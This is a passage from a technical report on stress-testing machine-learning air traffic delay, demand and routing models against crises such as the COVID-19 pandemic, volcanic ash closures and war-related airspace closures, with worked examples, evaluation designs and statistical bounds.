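Routine data cleaning can remove a crisis from the data. Jatavallabha and colleagues dropped cancelled and diverted flights, which were 2.87% of their records. They later dropped another 44,035 flights that arrived more than 154 minutes late, and they acknowledge that their model is not valid beyond that point. The longest delay before this cut was 2,934 minutes, or about two days. If an airline cancels its 100 worst-affected flights and runs the other 100 on time, a dataset without cancellations shows no disruption that day. Testers should therefore score cancellations as a separate outcome.

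The replay also needs a baseline to compare the model with, which could be a simple rule such as "the delay will stay as it is now" or "use the average for this departure hour". When capacity collapses, basic queue arithmetic is hard to beat. For example, if 120 flights want to pass in one hour through airspace that can take 40, the last of them will wait about two hours. If the model cannot improve on this kind of estimate during a crisis, there is no good reason to use it then.

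Testers can also compare the model's output with what human managers achieved. This is fairly easy for a forecast, provided someone kept the numbers that managers had on their screens. It is harder for a recommendation, because testers have to simulate what would have happened if managers had followed the model's advice. Hindsight is also a problem, since everyone on the test team knows how the crisis ended. One remedy is to give the model's plan and the original managers' plan, unlabelled, to experienced managers who did not work that day, along with only the information available at the time.

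Finally, the testers should run the same test across an uneventful period, as a placebo. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a model failed because of the crisis or because time had passed since its training. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study from outside aviation of a method for putting error ranges around predictions, included a placebo test alongside its COVID-19 test. For the placebo, the model was trained on data from 2018 and tested on the second half of 2019. Performance degraded 6 to 143 times less than it did across the start of the pandemic, although the training periods were not quite comparable.

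### Scoring each type of day separately

Suppose a team must choose between two delay models, and crises make up 1% of days. The figures are invented and show the average error in minutes.

| | Ordinary days | Crisis days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 90 | 8.82 |
| Model B | 9 | 40 | 9.31 |

Model A has the lower overall average error, at 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 90 = 8.82 minutes. But it is only one minute better than B on ordinary days and 50 minutes worse in a crisis. B is the better choice if a minute of error does more than about twice as much harm in a crisis as on an ordinary day. B would also have the lower unweighted average if crises made up more than one day in 51. The team should report the two kinds of day separately and let whoever is responsible for the consequences decide how to weight them.

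Averages are even less informative for real delays. In *Statistical Characterization of Airplane Delays*, Mitsokapas, Schäfer and colleagues (2021) found that long delays at British airports become rarer only slowly as their length increases, so extreme delays are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. At Heathrow during the first COVID-19 lockdown, the average flight arrived about 25 minutes early, compared with 5 minutes early before the pandemic, but that average didn't reveal that some flights still arrived more than three hours late.

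Testers can also misjudge a model if they choose crisis days by how long the delays turned out to be. For example, delays on a certain type of foggy morning might be 20 minutes half the time and 100 minutes the other half, so the correct average forecast is 60 minutes. If the testers select only the mornings with 100-minute delays, this forecast looks 40 minutes too low, while a crude model that always predicts 100 minutes looks perfect.

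Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, describe the same problem in weather forecasting, where even an ideal forecast of the average seems to underpredict more and more as testers select more extreme outcomes. They address this by setting thresholds from earlier records and scoring every case, so that false alarms count as well as misses. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, likewise attribute many of the reported failures of AI weather models on extremes to unsuitable scoring. For air traffic, a team could define a crisis day as one on which a centre declared less than 70% of its usual capacity. The test would then include days when capacity fell that low but traffic remained manageable.

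Testers can count the hours in which the model's advice would have put more aircraft into a sector than the sector could handle. This count is more direct evidence about safety than errors in predicted delay, but a replay cannot show whether the controller would have kept those aircraft apart.

### COVID-19 as a test of learned models

The pandemic is the obvious event to replay because it was enormous and well recorded, though it tested air traffic systems with very little traffic rather than too much. According to FAA and EUROCONTROL's *Special report on the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), traffic in mid-April 2020 was 90% below the 2019 level in Europe and 65% below it in the United States. Most measures of service improved.

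| Main 34 airports in each region | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals no more than 15 minutes late, 2019 | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| The same, 2020 | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| Flow management delay per flight, 2019 | 2.51 minutes | 2.04 minutes |
| The same, early 2021 | 0.09 minutes | 0.48 minutes |

A model trained on 2019 data would probably have predicted too much delay during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is an error on the cautious side. In an airspace closure, the same reliance on data from a normal year could lead it to predict too little. European managers and control centres also removed about 1,200 route restrictions during the pandemic, so a route model could have kept predicting detours that no longer applied. Passing a COVID-19 backtest therefore shows that a model can handle light traffic and relaxed rules, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform when the usual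 number of flights has to fit through half the usual airspace.

For a COVID-19 experiment in *Aeolus*, Xu and colleagues trained three models on US flights from March to August 2020, and the same three on July and August alone. They tested both sets on flights from September and October 2020. The models trained on the shorter, calmer period did slightly better, with ranking scores of 0.616, 0.553 and 0.554, compared with 0.606, 0.533 and 0.531 for those trained on all six months. The paper gives the average gain as 0.023, but the average of these three gains is about 0.018.

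All the training data come from inside the pandemic, so this experiment does not measure what happens when a model trained on data from normal conditions enters a crisis. The longer training period contains the shorter one, so the comparison shows only the effect of adding four very abnormal months. Even that effect is uncertain, because July and August were closer in time to the test, and their data might have been more useful for that reason alone.

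The closest aviation example of a model trained on normal data and then applied to the pandemic comes from ticket sales. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) describes a model, trained on data from March to December 2019, that predicted whether an international airline's customers would buy extras. Its ranking score fell from 75% in training to 50%, no better than chance. Customers had begun to book later, travel alone and buy one-way tickets. The developers had checked the model thoroughly with K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into K parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the rest. All the parts came from before the pandemic, so the check could not have revealed the problem. The result is weak evidence of how much a traffic forecast would have worsened, but it shows that a check on normal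 data can completely miss a collapse in performance.

A study of electricity forecasting has a cleaner design to copy. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) trained models on data from 2009 to 2018, validated them on 2019, tested them on 2020 and reported errors by season. Errors rose significantly in spring and summer. One type of network lost much less accuracy than the others, possibly because it had fitted the earlier years less closely. If so, choosing the model with the lowest error on normal data may mean choosing one that loses more accuracy in a crisis.

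Anyone could run the equivalent test on US flight delays, since *Aeolus* covers 2016 to 2024. They would train a model on 2016 to 2018, tune it on 2019, then freeze it and score it month by month through 2020. Repeating the test one year earlier would show how much of any decline in accuracy to expect simply because the training data is getting older. The same test for sector traffic would need the flow managers' own archives, including the restrictions in force each day.

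### Drift in ordinary years

Models also lose accuracy without any crisis. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (Giusti, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this in aviation, used flights from Brazil's ten busiest airports between 2000 and 2018. "Concept drift" here means a statistically significant change in the data from one period to the next. The researchers tested for it by comparing the share of delayed flights and found it in about 62% of the year-to-year comparisons. Models retrained every year or whenever the test detected drift usually ranked above models trained once. About half of the best combinations used three years of training data, the longest period the study tried.

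Giusti and colleagues also found that accuracy was a poor measure of model performance. Only about 20% of flights were delayed, and the models that were best at finding them tended to have lower accuracy.

More recent work on US traffic complicates the advice to favour fresh data. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, used flights from 2010 to 2025 to build very simple models, each of which predicted arrival delay from one characteristic: departure hour, airline, origin, destination or day of the week. Each model trained on five months of flights and predicted delays in the next month. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the other months another characteristic was slightly better, usually for only a month or two at a time.

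A team that picked its model using only the latest month would therefore have kept switching to one that was about to lose its advantage. With samples of 250 flights a month or more, giving every past month equal weight led to better choices. Relying on the latest month worked better only in September and October, when the summer pattern ended. Baranovski ran the same comparison on US earnings, where education overtook sex as the best predictor of pay in 1983 and stayed ahead. Equal weighting took until 1990 to reflect the change. Giving recent data extra weight therefore makes sense when a change lasts, as when a country closes its airspace for years, but not when it is over in a week. The flight data left out cancellations and capped delays at 120 minutes, so the study covers ordinary drift and provides little evidence about severe days.

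Recent evidence from Europe is thinner. The study by Aghanya and colleagues described earlier compared continents over the same months, so it did not test ageing. The closest recent European test concerns trains. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) trained tree-based models on one period and tested them on another. Models that used only the network's layout kept their accuracy, while those with more kinds of inputs tended to lose some. Adding weather data did not consistently help. Weather varies little across a country as small as the Netherlands, so the models could use it to infer the month but not which train would be late. A flow model trained on a single control centre could also learn to use weather as a proxy for the month.

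### Why tree-based models level off

Many delay models consist of decision trees, and these have a specific weakness in a crisis. A tree divides the possible inputs into boxes by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "are more than 55 flights planned this hour?" Its prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in the same box:

$$f(x) = \sum_m c_m\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in R_m\}, \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i:\,x_i \in R_m} y_i$$

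Here *R*ₘ is a box, *n*ₘ is the number of training cases in it and *c*ₘ is their average outcome. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the tree can never predict a longer delay than the longest one in its training data. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same limit. The random forest that Jatavallabha and colleagues trained after removing long delays cannot predict a delay of more than 154 minutes.

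The inputs have a similar limit. Suppose the busiest hours on record had about 60 planned flights, the tree's last question is whether there are more than 55, and the hours with more than 55 had an average delay of 15 minutes. The tree will predict 15 minutes for both 60 and 120 flights, other things being equal. But if there is room for only 40 flights an hour, 120 flights would wait about an hour on average. Boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, can predict slightly more than the largest outcome in the data because their predictions are added together. But as the number of flights rises, each tree's prediction stops changing after its last question, so the sum eventually stops changing too.

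One remedy is to use the queue calculation for the basic forecast and train the trees only to correct it. Outside the range of the training data, the correction stays constant while the basic forecast keeps rising with demand. Neural networks and linear models do not level off in the same way, but the data does little to constrain their predictions outside that range, which may be too high or too low.

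Learned models sometimes perform well on events outside their records. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned weather models with a leading physics-based system on temperatures and winds in 2022 that broke local records going back to 1979. All five systems produce a range of possible outcomes rather than a single forecast. The learned models did better on record heat and cold at almost every lead time from two to ten days. As records were broken by wider margins, their advantage grew for heat, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records, but shrank for wind. Air traffic is probably a harder case, because people can change its rules in an afternoon by closing airspace or halving the number of flights a centre accepts, while the atmosphere obeys the same physics on a record day as on any other.

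### How little ten crises prove

Suppose a model gets through *n* past crises without a failure, and "failure" has a definition that the team wrote down beforehand. If its true failure rate is *p* and the crises are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Crises without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
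|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that passes all ten replays could thus still fail in one crisis out of four. A single failure among the ten would raise the bound to 39%. Getting it below 1% would take about 299 crises without a failure, but the United States has had only two nationwide ground stops since September 2001.

Even these bounds are too optimistic, because real crises are not independent draws from a fixed pool, and results within one event share a cause. The network failure of November 2026 affected 17 control centres, but a model that coped at all 17 has passed much closer to one test than 17. As a rough correction, survey statisticians treat *N* results as about *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where *m* is the number of results from each event and ρ is the correlation between them. Ten crises scored at 20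 airports each give 200 results. With a correlation of 0.5, these count as about 19 independent results, which raises the upper bound from 1.5% to nearly 15%.

After a crisis, engineers repair the fault and managers rewrite the procedures, so the next failure tends to be of a different kind. The sample is also biased toward events that left good records, and a failure of the data network destroys the records a replay would need. The formula applies only to future crises that resemble those in the sample, and no calculation can show how many will.

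Replays are still worth doing, mainly because they can expose specific faults. If a model recommends sending traffic into a closed sector in even one replay, the team can trace and fix the fault without needing statistics to show that it matters. Measuring the size of each error also provides more information from ten events than recording only whether the model passed or failed. Simulated events can add more cases, though the team has to show separately that they are realistic.

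### Whether to train on the crises

Crises are rare, and any used for training cannot also be used for testing. The reason to train on them is that they contain the only examples of extreme conditions. They also set the highest value a tree-based model can predict. If a team removes every severe day from the training data to improve average performance, the model will be unable to forecast one.

One argument against training on crisis data is that it can make ordinary forecasts less accurate. The *Aeolus* experiment is some evidence of this, since adding the worst months of 2020 made the models slightly worse that autumn, though there are other possible explanations. A model may also memorise the details of the one ash cloud or strike it has seen and apply them to the next, which closes different routes. Crisis records also reflect managers' emergency decisions, which a model should not treat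 as the normal response to a quiet sector.

A team can largely determine whether to train the model on past crises by leaving out one at a time. If it has eight recorded crises, for example, it sets one aside untouched and works with the other seven. It trains seven versions of the model, each on ordinary traffic plus a different six of the seven crises, and tests each version on the seventh. It then repeats the tests with no crises in the training data. If the versions trained on crises do better on the one left out, without getting noticeably worse on ordinary days, the crises belong in the training set. If not, the team should leave them out and plan to switch the model off when conditions become that unusual.

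The model that goes into service can then train on all seven, and the team tests it once on the sealed crisis as a final check. The most recent crisis is usually the best to seal, because its procedures and equipment are closest to current ones. If the model fails and the developers adjust it in response, that crisis has become training data, and they will need another for the next test.

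## Testing against a large airspace closure such as volcanic ash

A volcanic ash closure is the reverse of the COVID-19 test because airlines want to fly their usual schedules but much of the airspace is closed. Europe has had one such closure on a continental scale, in April 2010, and regulators changed the rule that led to it before the eruption ended.

### The 2010 closure and the change of rule

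The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted on 14 April 2010, and the wind carried its ash into some of the busiest airspace in the world. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. According to Alemanno's *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis* (2010), most European aviation authorities closed their airspace, and the six-day closure led airlines to cancel more than 100,000 flights and kept about ten million passengers from travelling. *The European air traffic management response to volcanic ash crises* dates the near-complete closure from 15 to 21 April and puts airlines' losses at over $1.8 billion. Counts that cover eight days probably include the gradual reopening.

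FlightGlobal reported that the closure spread to the core of Europe within 48 hours of the first warning, and that more than 20 countries eventually declared airspace unavailable, effectively closing some 300 airports. Traffic fell by 79%, from the usual 28,000 or so flights a day to about 5,900. Zurich airport filled up with delayed aircraft and refused diverted flights, so parking space became a limit as well as airspace.

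According to AIN's *Flashback* (2022), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, advised operators at the time to avoid any ash, whatever its concentration. This had worked tolerably well because most eruptions affect areas with little traffic. Over Europe, however, even very thin ash could close a country's airspace. UK air traffic control announced that it would not clear flights into contaminated airspace, and other countries soon did the same.

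Regulators needed to know how much ash an engine could tolerate. *A history of ash and aviation*, by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes how they stopped banning flight through any ash and instead set a limit on its concentration. The new rule also required inspections of engines and airframes between flights. Test flights continued to measure the ash. UK airspace reopened at 22:00 on 20 April, and nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the new limit. Thicker ash returned between 3 and 5 May, exceeding the limit and closing airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

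European regulators later divided ash into bands by concentration. The CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* lists low contamination as 0.2 to 2 milligrams per cubic metre, medium as 2 to 4, and high as 4 or more. An airline could seek permission to fly in some ash by submitting a safety case, a documented argument that the flights would be safe. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled only 900 of 90,000 planned flights. The CAA credits the new rules, but the eruption and the winds were also different, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

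The April 2010 records therefore combine an ash cloud with decisions that nobody would make today. A team running a backtest can still use the records of ash, winds and planned flights, but it should apply the current rule and simulate the resulting closures. In *Clearing the air*, the Met Office, the UK's weather service, estimates that the same eruption would now cause half the disruption. If that is right, and cancellations fell in proportion, airlines would still cancel about 50,000 flights.

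### How ash forecasts reach airlines

Nine volcanic ash advisory centres cover the world. When an observatory, a satellite or a pilot reports ash, the responsible centre estimates how much ash the volcano has released and how high it has risen. The centre then uses a computer model to predict where the forecast winds will carry the ash. It publishes an advisory and a map, which national weather offices use to issue a SIGMET, a formal warning of hazardous weather for their own airspace. Airlines load these warnings into their flight-planning software.

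Ash by itself is common. ICAO's *Combined APAC VAAC Management Report* (2026) counts 13,771 advisories in 2025, but the centres in Darwin and Washington issued over 80% of them. The London centre, which is responsible for Iceland, issued six, plus 51 for tests and exercises. So there is plenty of data on airlines flying around ash in Indonesia and Latin America, but hardly any for the crowded routes of northern Europe.

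The traditional advisory draws the ash as a polygon with few corners, at six-hour intervals. The polygon tends to cover more airspace than the ash does. Since 2010 the London and Toulouse centres have also published concentration charts, which Shorey (2025), of the Met Office, describes as having three height levels, three concentration bands and four time steps.

A more detailed service began at those two centres on 27 November 2025. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) gives its minimum resolution as one value for every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, in 12 layers each 5,000 feet deep, every three hours up to 24 hours ahead. The centres update it at least every six hours. They also publish the probability that the concentration will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The other seven centres were due to follow from 26 November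 2026, but Tokyo will start only after a system update, which it expects to finish in early 2028.

Three details of this service can cause problems for a learned tool that uses it. "High" now starts at 5 milligrams instead of 4, so category labels in older archives don't match the new ones. The new forecast and the traditional polygon can disagree, because a forecaster draws the polygon from several sources. And if a centre's model cannot reproduce how the ash is moving, the centre may issue only the polygon, so the tool may lose its best input during the eruptions that are hardest to forecast.

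### Hayli Gubbi, November 2025

The new forecasts had their first real trial on 23 November 2025, four days before their official launch, when the Ethiopian volcano Hayli Gubbi erupted. It had no previously recorded eruptions and no dedicated ground instruments. *The first documented volcanic eruption of Hayli Gubbi, Afar, Ethiopia* (Ayalew, Fontijn and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images to place the start between 07:54 and 08:31 UTC. The Toulouse centre issued its first advisory at 14:55, more than six hours later, when the ash was already crossing the southern Red Sea.

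The warnings then had to pass through national weather offices, and ICAO's *Volcanic Ash SIGMET Issuance* (2025) records what went wrong. Nobody received a warning from Yemen, which was first in the ash's path. Oman issued its first warning at 20:22, soon after a forecast first showed ash reaching its airspace, but used the code for ordinary hazardous weather instead of the code for volcanic ash. It did not send a correctly coded warning until at least six and a half hours later. The heights in Oman's warnings didn't match those in the advisory, and neighbouring countries left a thin gap between the areas they marked. Flight-tracking data suggest that some aircraft were still crossing the area of forecast ash.

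Estimates of the ash's height also differed. Ayalew and colleagues put the higher plume at 10 to 12 km, while the London centre reported ash up to 50,000 feet, or about 15 km. Winds vary with height, so a forecast that starts the ash at the wrong height can send it in the wrong direction.

The effect on service was moderate. *Ethiopian volcano ash forces Indian carriers to cancel flights* (Sunday Times, 2025) reported that Air India cancelled 11 flights to check aircraft that had flown over affected areas. *India Cancels Flights After Ethiopia’s Hayli Gubbi Volcano Eruption* (Outlook India) reported that Akasa Air, IndiGo and KLM also cancelled flights. India's regulator told airlines to avoid the ash and report any encounters. The Toulouse centre handed responsibility to the Tokyo centre on 24 November, and the ash had dispersed by early on 26 November. The London centre's model gave results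 largely consistent with those from Toulouse, which is encouraging, but both models could still be wrong.

A learned routing tool that relied on SIGMETs alone would have treated Yemen's airspace as clear. If its software identified ash warnings by their code, it would also have discarded Oman's warnings for most of the night. The tool would have needed the original advisories as a second source, and a rule against assuming that ash stops at a border just because the next country has issued no warning.

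### Why a model trained on open airspace fails

The most basic problem is that many models have no input for a closure. Marcos, García-Cantú and Herranz (2018), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Air Traffic Route Choice Modelling*, predicted which route a flight would take from the route's length, its navigation charges and how often flights on it had been regulated. One of their models gives each route *r* a score *u*ᵣ based on these three characteristics and turns the scores into probabilities:

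$$P(r) = \frac{e^{u_r}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

The exponential of any number is positive, so every route on the list receives some share of the traffic, including a closed one. If the closed route was the shortest before the closure, it remains the shortest afterwards. Its share could also increase, since a sector with no flights has no regulated flights. Marcos and colleagues acknowledge that their models lacked information on which routes were available and could assign flights to closed routes.

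Models are also biased towards habitual routes, because those are what the data contain. Marcos and colleagues had 1,009 training flights from the Canary Islands to London. Of these, 965 used the three most popular routes, which all appear to cross France. Two other routes, with 13 and 10 flights, entered British airspace through Ireland. The researchers grouped these two under "other" because so few flights used them, which was sensible for ordinary days, but they are the routes that would matter most if France closed.

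Mateos (2021) writes in *ML techniques for seamless traffic demand prediction* that a similar model "cannot deal with new (or unavailable) routes". Newer designs can have the same weakness. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1.15 million segments of aircraft tracks around San Francisco, without charts or route labels, and the model reproduced the shape of a published departure procedure. But a model that learns the airspace only from past tracks has to infer a closure from aircraft that have already turned away.

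A closure can still cause forecast errors after it ends. Suppose a demand model uses last week's traffic at the same hour as an input. A week after a six-day closure, that input is zero or close to it, and the model may forecast light traffic while airlines are working through their backlog. EUROCONTROL's PREDICT tool would make the same error if its staff didn't choose a different reference day.

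### Where the displaced flights go

A closure also changes traffic in sectors that stay open. Suppose three neighbouring sectors, A, B and C, normally carry 40, 30 and 20 flights an hour, with capacities of 45, 40 and 30. Then ash closes A. The table shows several predictions of how many flights will enter each sector per hour.

| | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C | Held or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
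| Capacity after the closure | 0 | 40 | 30 | |
| Forecast by a model that has only seen A open | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| All of A's flights move to B | 0 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| A's flights split in the usual ratio of B to C | 0 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| B and C filled to capacity | 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The model's forecasts for B and C are dangerous because they look reasonable. A flow manager can see at once that a forecast of 40 flights in a closed sector is wrong, but a forecast of 30 in B looks like any other day. If all of A's flights move to B, B receives 70 flights an hour against a capacity of 40. This may overload its controllers, which is a safety problem even though B has no ash.

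The fourth row shows what happens if a developer deletes the closed route from the formula above. B and C keep their relative shares of 30 to 20, so they receive 24 and 16 of A's 40 flights, which puts both sectors over capacity. Marcos and colleagues recognised that their formula ignores how crowding affects choices. They considered this acceptable because most of the congestion on a route comes from flights between other pairs of cities. In a closure, though, flights between hundreds of pairs of cities change route at the same time.

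No routing can avoid holding some flights. If *D* is the total demand and *C*ₛ is the capacity of each sector *s* that remains open, the number of flights an hour that managers must hold or cancel is at least

$$H_{\min} = \max\Big(0,\; D - \sum_{s\ \text{open}} C_s\Big)$$

Here that is 90 − (40 + 30) = 20 flights an hour. B and C have 20 spare places between them, but A has 40 flights to place. If a tool's plan reroutes all 40, it contains a mistake that this sum can reveal without any machine learning. The true minimum may be higher, because some of A's flights may be unable to reach B or C, and detours keep aircraft in each sector for longer.

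If A stays closed for six hours and airlines cancel no flights, 120 held flights will be waiting when it reopens. The three sectors can then take 115 flights an hour. Normal demand is 90, which leaves room for 25 held flights an hour, so clearing the backlog takes 120 ÷ 25 = 4.8 hours.

An adviser that considers flights one at a time can cause the overload itself. If it checks each of A's flights against the same forecast of 30 in B, it will find ten free places every time and may send all 40 to B. It has to update the count after each proposal, without waiting for managers to accept it.

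### When the closed area moves

Ash drifts, and forecasters revise where they expect it to go. An airline may file a flight plan four hours before departure, and the aircraft may reach the ash several hours after takeoff. By then, the volcanic ash advisory centre will probably have updated its forecast at least once.

Suppose managers in the example fill B and C and hold 20 flights an hour. The next forecast then moves the ash from A to B. A can now take 45 flights an hour and C is still full with 30, so the number held falls from 20 to 15. To hold five fewer flights an hour, managers have to find new routes for all 40 that were going through B. Some of those flights will already be airborne, and controllers will have to reroute them. A tool that changes its advice with every new forecast may therefore create more work than it saves. Testers should record how often the advice for the same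 flight changes, as well as how good each version is.

The probabilities in the new ash forecasts help with this, but they are easy to misuse. If A has a 20% chance of closing, the average forecast for A is 32 flights an hour. The actual number will almost certainly be either 40 or zero, because the same cloud affects all 40 flights. A demand model should give a separate forecast for each case, so that managers can plan for both.

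### Closures caused by war

Ukraine closed its airspace to civil traffic when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and it has stayed closed. Kyiv Post reported that EUROCONTROL's traffic forecast for 2023 to 2029 assumed Ukrainian and Russian airspace would remain unavailable throughout. The forecast explicitly excluded unexpected closures, reopenings and new routes.

Retraining works for a long closure, such as one caused by a war. If a model trains on the most recent 12 months of traffic, half of its data come from the closure after six months, and all of them after a year. A six-day ash closure makes up at most about 1.6% of the data, and it ends before most teams would have retrained. However, a model that has fully adapted to a war may not adjust when the airspace reopens. One trained only on traffic since Ukraine's airspace closed in 2022 has no examples of flights crossing the country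 and may keep routing traffic around it.

The Middle East is harder to plan for. Iran, Iraq, Israel and Jordan closed airspace during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and conflict closed airspace in the region again in 2026. On the first day of such a closure, nobody knows whether it will last a week or several years, or whether to treat it as a temporary interruption or a lasting change. A team could keep two versions of the model, one trained with the closure and one without, and choose between them based on the airspace's official status.

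Developers have tended to leave out disrupted routes. Dolman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting of Airline En Route Delay for Individual Flights with Supervised Learning*, chose flights from North America to Amsterdam partly because unrest in the Middle East and Russia had disrupted routes to Asia. This was a reasonable way to get clean data, but an airline can learn little about delay predictions on its disrupted routes from their average error of about 3.4 minutes.

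Their design could help in a closure because it predicts how much the actual flight time will differ from the time in the latest flight plan, rather than from the timetable. If a closure adds an hour to the planned route, the plan already includes that hour and the model doesn't have to predict it. The model would still have to predict congestion along the detour.

### What researchers have tested

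No published study seems to have tested a learned routing or demand model on an ash closure. The available studies of route choice also don't include a before-and-after test on a war closure, although the closure of Ukraine's airspace would provide plenty of data. The closest evidence concerns ordinary changes to the route network.

Marcos and colleagues trained their models on flights from early 2016 and tested them on flights from early 2015, when charges and some routes were different. For the Canary Islands, the predicted number of flights per route correlated with the actual number at 0.998, compared with 0.989 for a simple baseline. But before the test, they updated the list of routes using 28 days of flights from the test period. In April 2010, a list that needed 28 days of flights would not have been ready until three weeks after the closure ended.

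Mateos, Martín and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by learning airlines' route preferences, such as low fuel use and low charges, so that a model could score routes that were not in its training data. They tested the idea on 52 weeks of KLM's short and medium-range flights. Dalmau and colleagues went further in the route-ranking study mentioned at the start. They obtained up to ten valid routes for each flight from EUROCONTROL's central system and trained a model to rank them. The central system checks each route against current restrictions, so the model doesn't need data on which airspace is closed.

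In forecasts made the day before, the ranker's top choice matched the general path of the final flight plan 77% of the time, compared with 76% for PREDICT. Dalmau and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and PREDICT was at a disadvantage because it is designed to forecast the first plan an airline files, not the last. The data came from the summer of 2024, and the test included no large closure.

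The researchers set the central system to propose only routes that airlines had flown in roughly the past year, so a large airspace closure could leave the ranker with no valid candidates for some flights. The system can also generate new routes, and a crisis version would need that option switched on. The ranker also uses each route's similarity to recently filed routes, and several of these similarity measures were among its most influential inputs. It might therefore give the highest rank to the valid route most like the old one, and that route would probably run along the edge of the ash.

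### What a closed-area rule solves

Developers should tell the software which airspace is closed and forbid any route through it. This rule prevents the most dangerous recommendation, and testers can check it exhaustively by looking for any proposed route that crosses the closed area at the wrong time and height. Even with this rule, a ranker that scores valid routes for each flight separately can send all 40 flights to sector B.

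Adding sector capacities solves more of the problem. *Data driven optimization for air traffic flow management with trajectory preferences* (De Giovanni, 2024) combines learned route preferences with an optimiser that gives each flight a feasible route and, if necessary, a ground delay. The method handled test cases with more than 32,000 flights in practical time. In the example, such an optimiser would fill B and C and hold 20 flights an hour, if its input data were correct.

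The remaining task is to get the numbers right. The capacities of B and C may fall if their controllers are dealing with unusual routes and worried pilots. Demand is also uncertain, because airlines will cancel some of the 90 flights and there is little data on which ones. Learned preferences may also mislead, since an airline that normally avoids expensive airspace may pay very high charges to get its aircraft home.

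The closed area also now differs between airlines. Airlines with their regulator's approval can use the new concentration forecasts to plan flights through some ash, while others must stay out. If half of A's 40 flights belong to airlines that can accept the forecast concentration, only 20 need to move, and B and C have exactly enough room for them. Applying the strictest boundary to every airline would hold 20 flights an hour unnecessarily, while applying the most permissive one would send aircraft into ash that their operators have no approval to enter. The software needs each operator's limit, and should keep an operator's flights out of all ash if its limit is missing.

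Flying through more ash reduces cancellations, so a tool scored only on cancellations would look better the more risk it took. The team should count routes that exceed an operator's ash limit separately, as safety failures that no reduction in delay can offset.

### Using ash exercises to test a learned tool

Aviation authorities already rehearse for eruptions. The main European and North Atlantic exercise, VOLCEX, takes place every year, and Iceland runs a smaller one, VOLCICE, every month. In VOLPAC25, a virtual exercise in March 2025, participants explained how they would respond to four eruptions. These exercises mostly test whether the centres issue the right messages, whether the messages arrive and whether people know what to do next.

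The ICAO management report describes faults found in tests in March and June 2026, when the Darwin and Montreal centres stood in for Washington. Their advisories did not appear on Washington's website or reach subscribers to its mailing list. When Darwin and Wellington tested their own backup arrangements in June, few users responded, and the centres could not tell why.

A team could test a learned tool in these exercises without much new equipment. London's forecasters simulate an eruption every day for practice, and the centre publishes the results through the same kind of data connection that airlines use for real ash, so that companies can develop their software. The team could connect a frozen copy of its tool to these simulated forecasts, combine them with that day's planned flights, and record the tool's advice without showing it to anyone on duty. The forecasters can also run exercises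 with past weather, so the team could combine the winds of April 2010 with today's schedule.

The daily simulations would test the tool on many ash clouds, but probably with clean data. The larger exercises could add faults from past events. In July 2025, for example, a London forecaster mistakenly issued ash areas for an Icelandic eruption that produced no significant ash, and the centre took 55 minutes to cancel them.

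| Event added to the exercise | Where it has happened | What the team counts |
|---|---|---|
| The first advisory comes six hours after the eruption | Hayli Gubbi, 2025 | Safety: flights the tool sends towards the ash in the meantime |
| One country issues no warning | Yemen, 2025 | Safety: routes proposed through ash in that country |
| A false ash area appears and then disappears | Iceland, July 2025 | Service: flights moved or held needlessly |
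| A full airport refuses diversions | Zurich, 2010 | Safety: airborne flights still sent there |
| The airspace reopens | Europe, April 2010 | Service: hours needed to clear the backlog. Safety: sectors over capacity during that time |

For each hour, the team can also compare the number of flights the tool holds with the minimum from the formula above. If the minimum is 20, holding 26 reduces service somewhat, while holding 12 means that the tool has overfilled a sector or failed to account for some flights. A suitable baseline is to fill the nearest open sectors in order and hold the remaining flights.

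The main limitation is that airlines keep flying their normal routes during an exercise, so the team has to simulate the displaced flights by assuming which flights each airline would cancel and how it would reroute the rest. Airline dispatchers who take part could replace some of those assumptions by preparing practice flight plans around the simulated ash. A few hundred such plans from each exercise would give developers examples of how airlines choose routes when their usual ones are closed, although dispatchers may choose differently when real passengers are waiting.

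## Testing against missing, false and manipulated data

A replay of an ash closure usually assumes that the aircraft positions, flight plans and warnings are correct, but in other crises the data themselves are unreliable. Jammed or faked satellite navigation signals affect flights somewhere in the world every day, and a model that receives wrong positions can still produce a forecast that looks normal.

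### The feeds a model depends on

Most flow models use some of the feeds below. Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it in transit.

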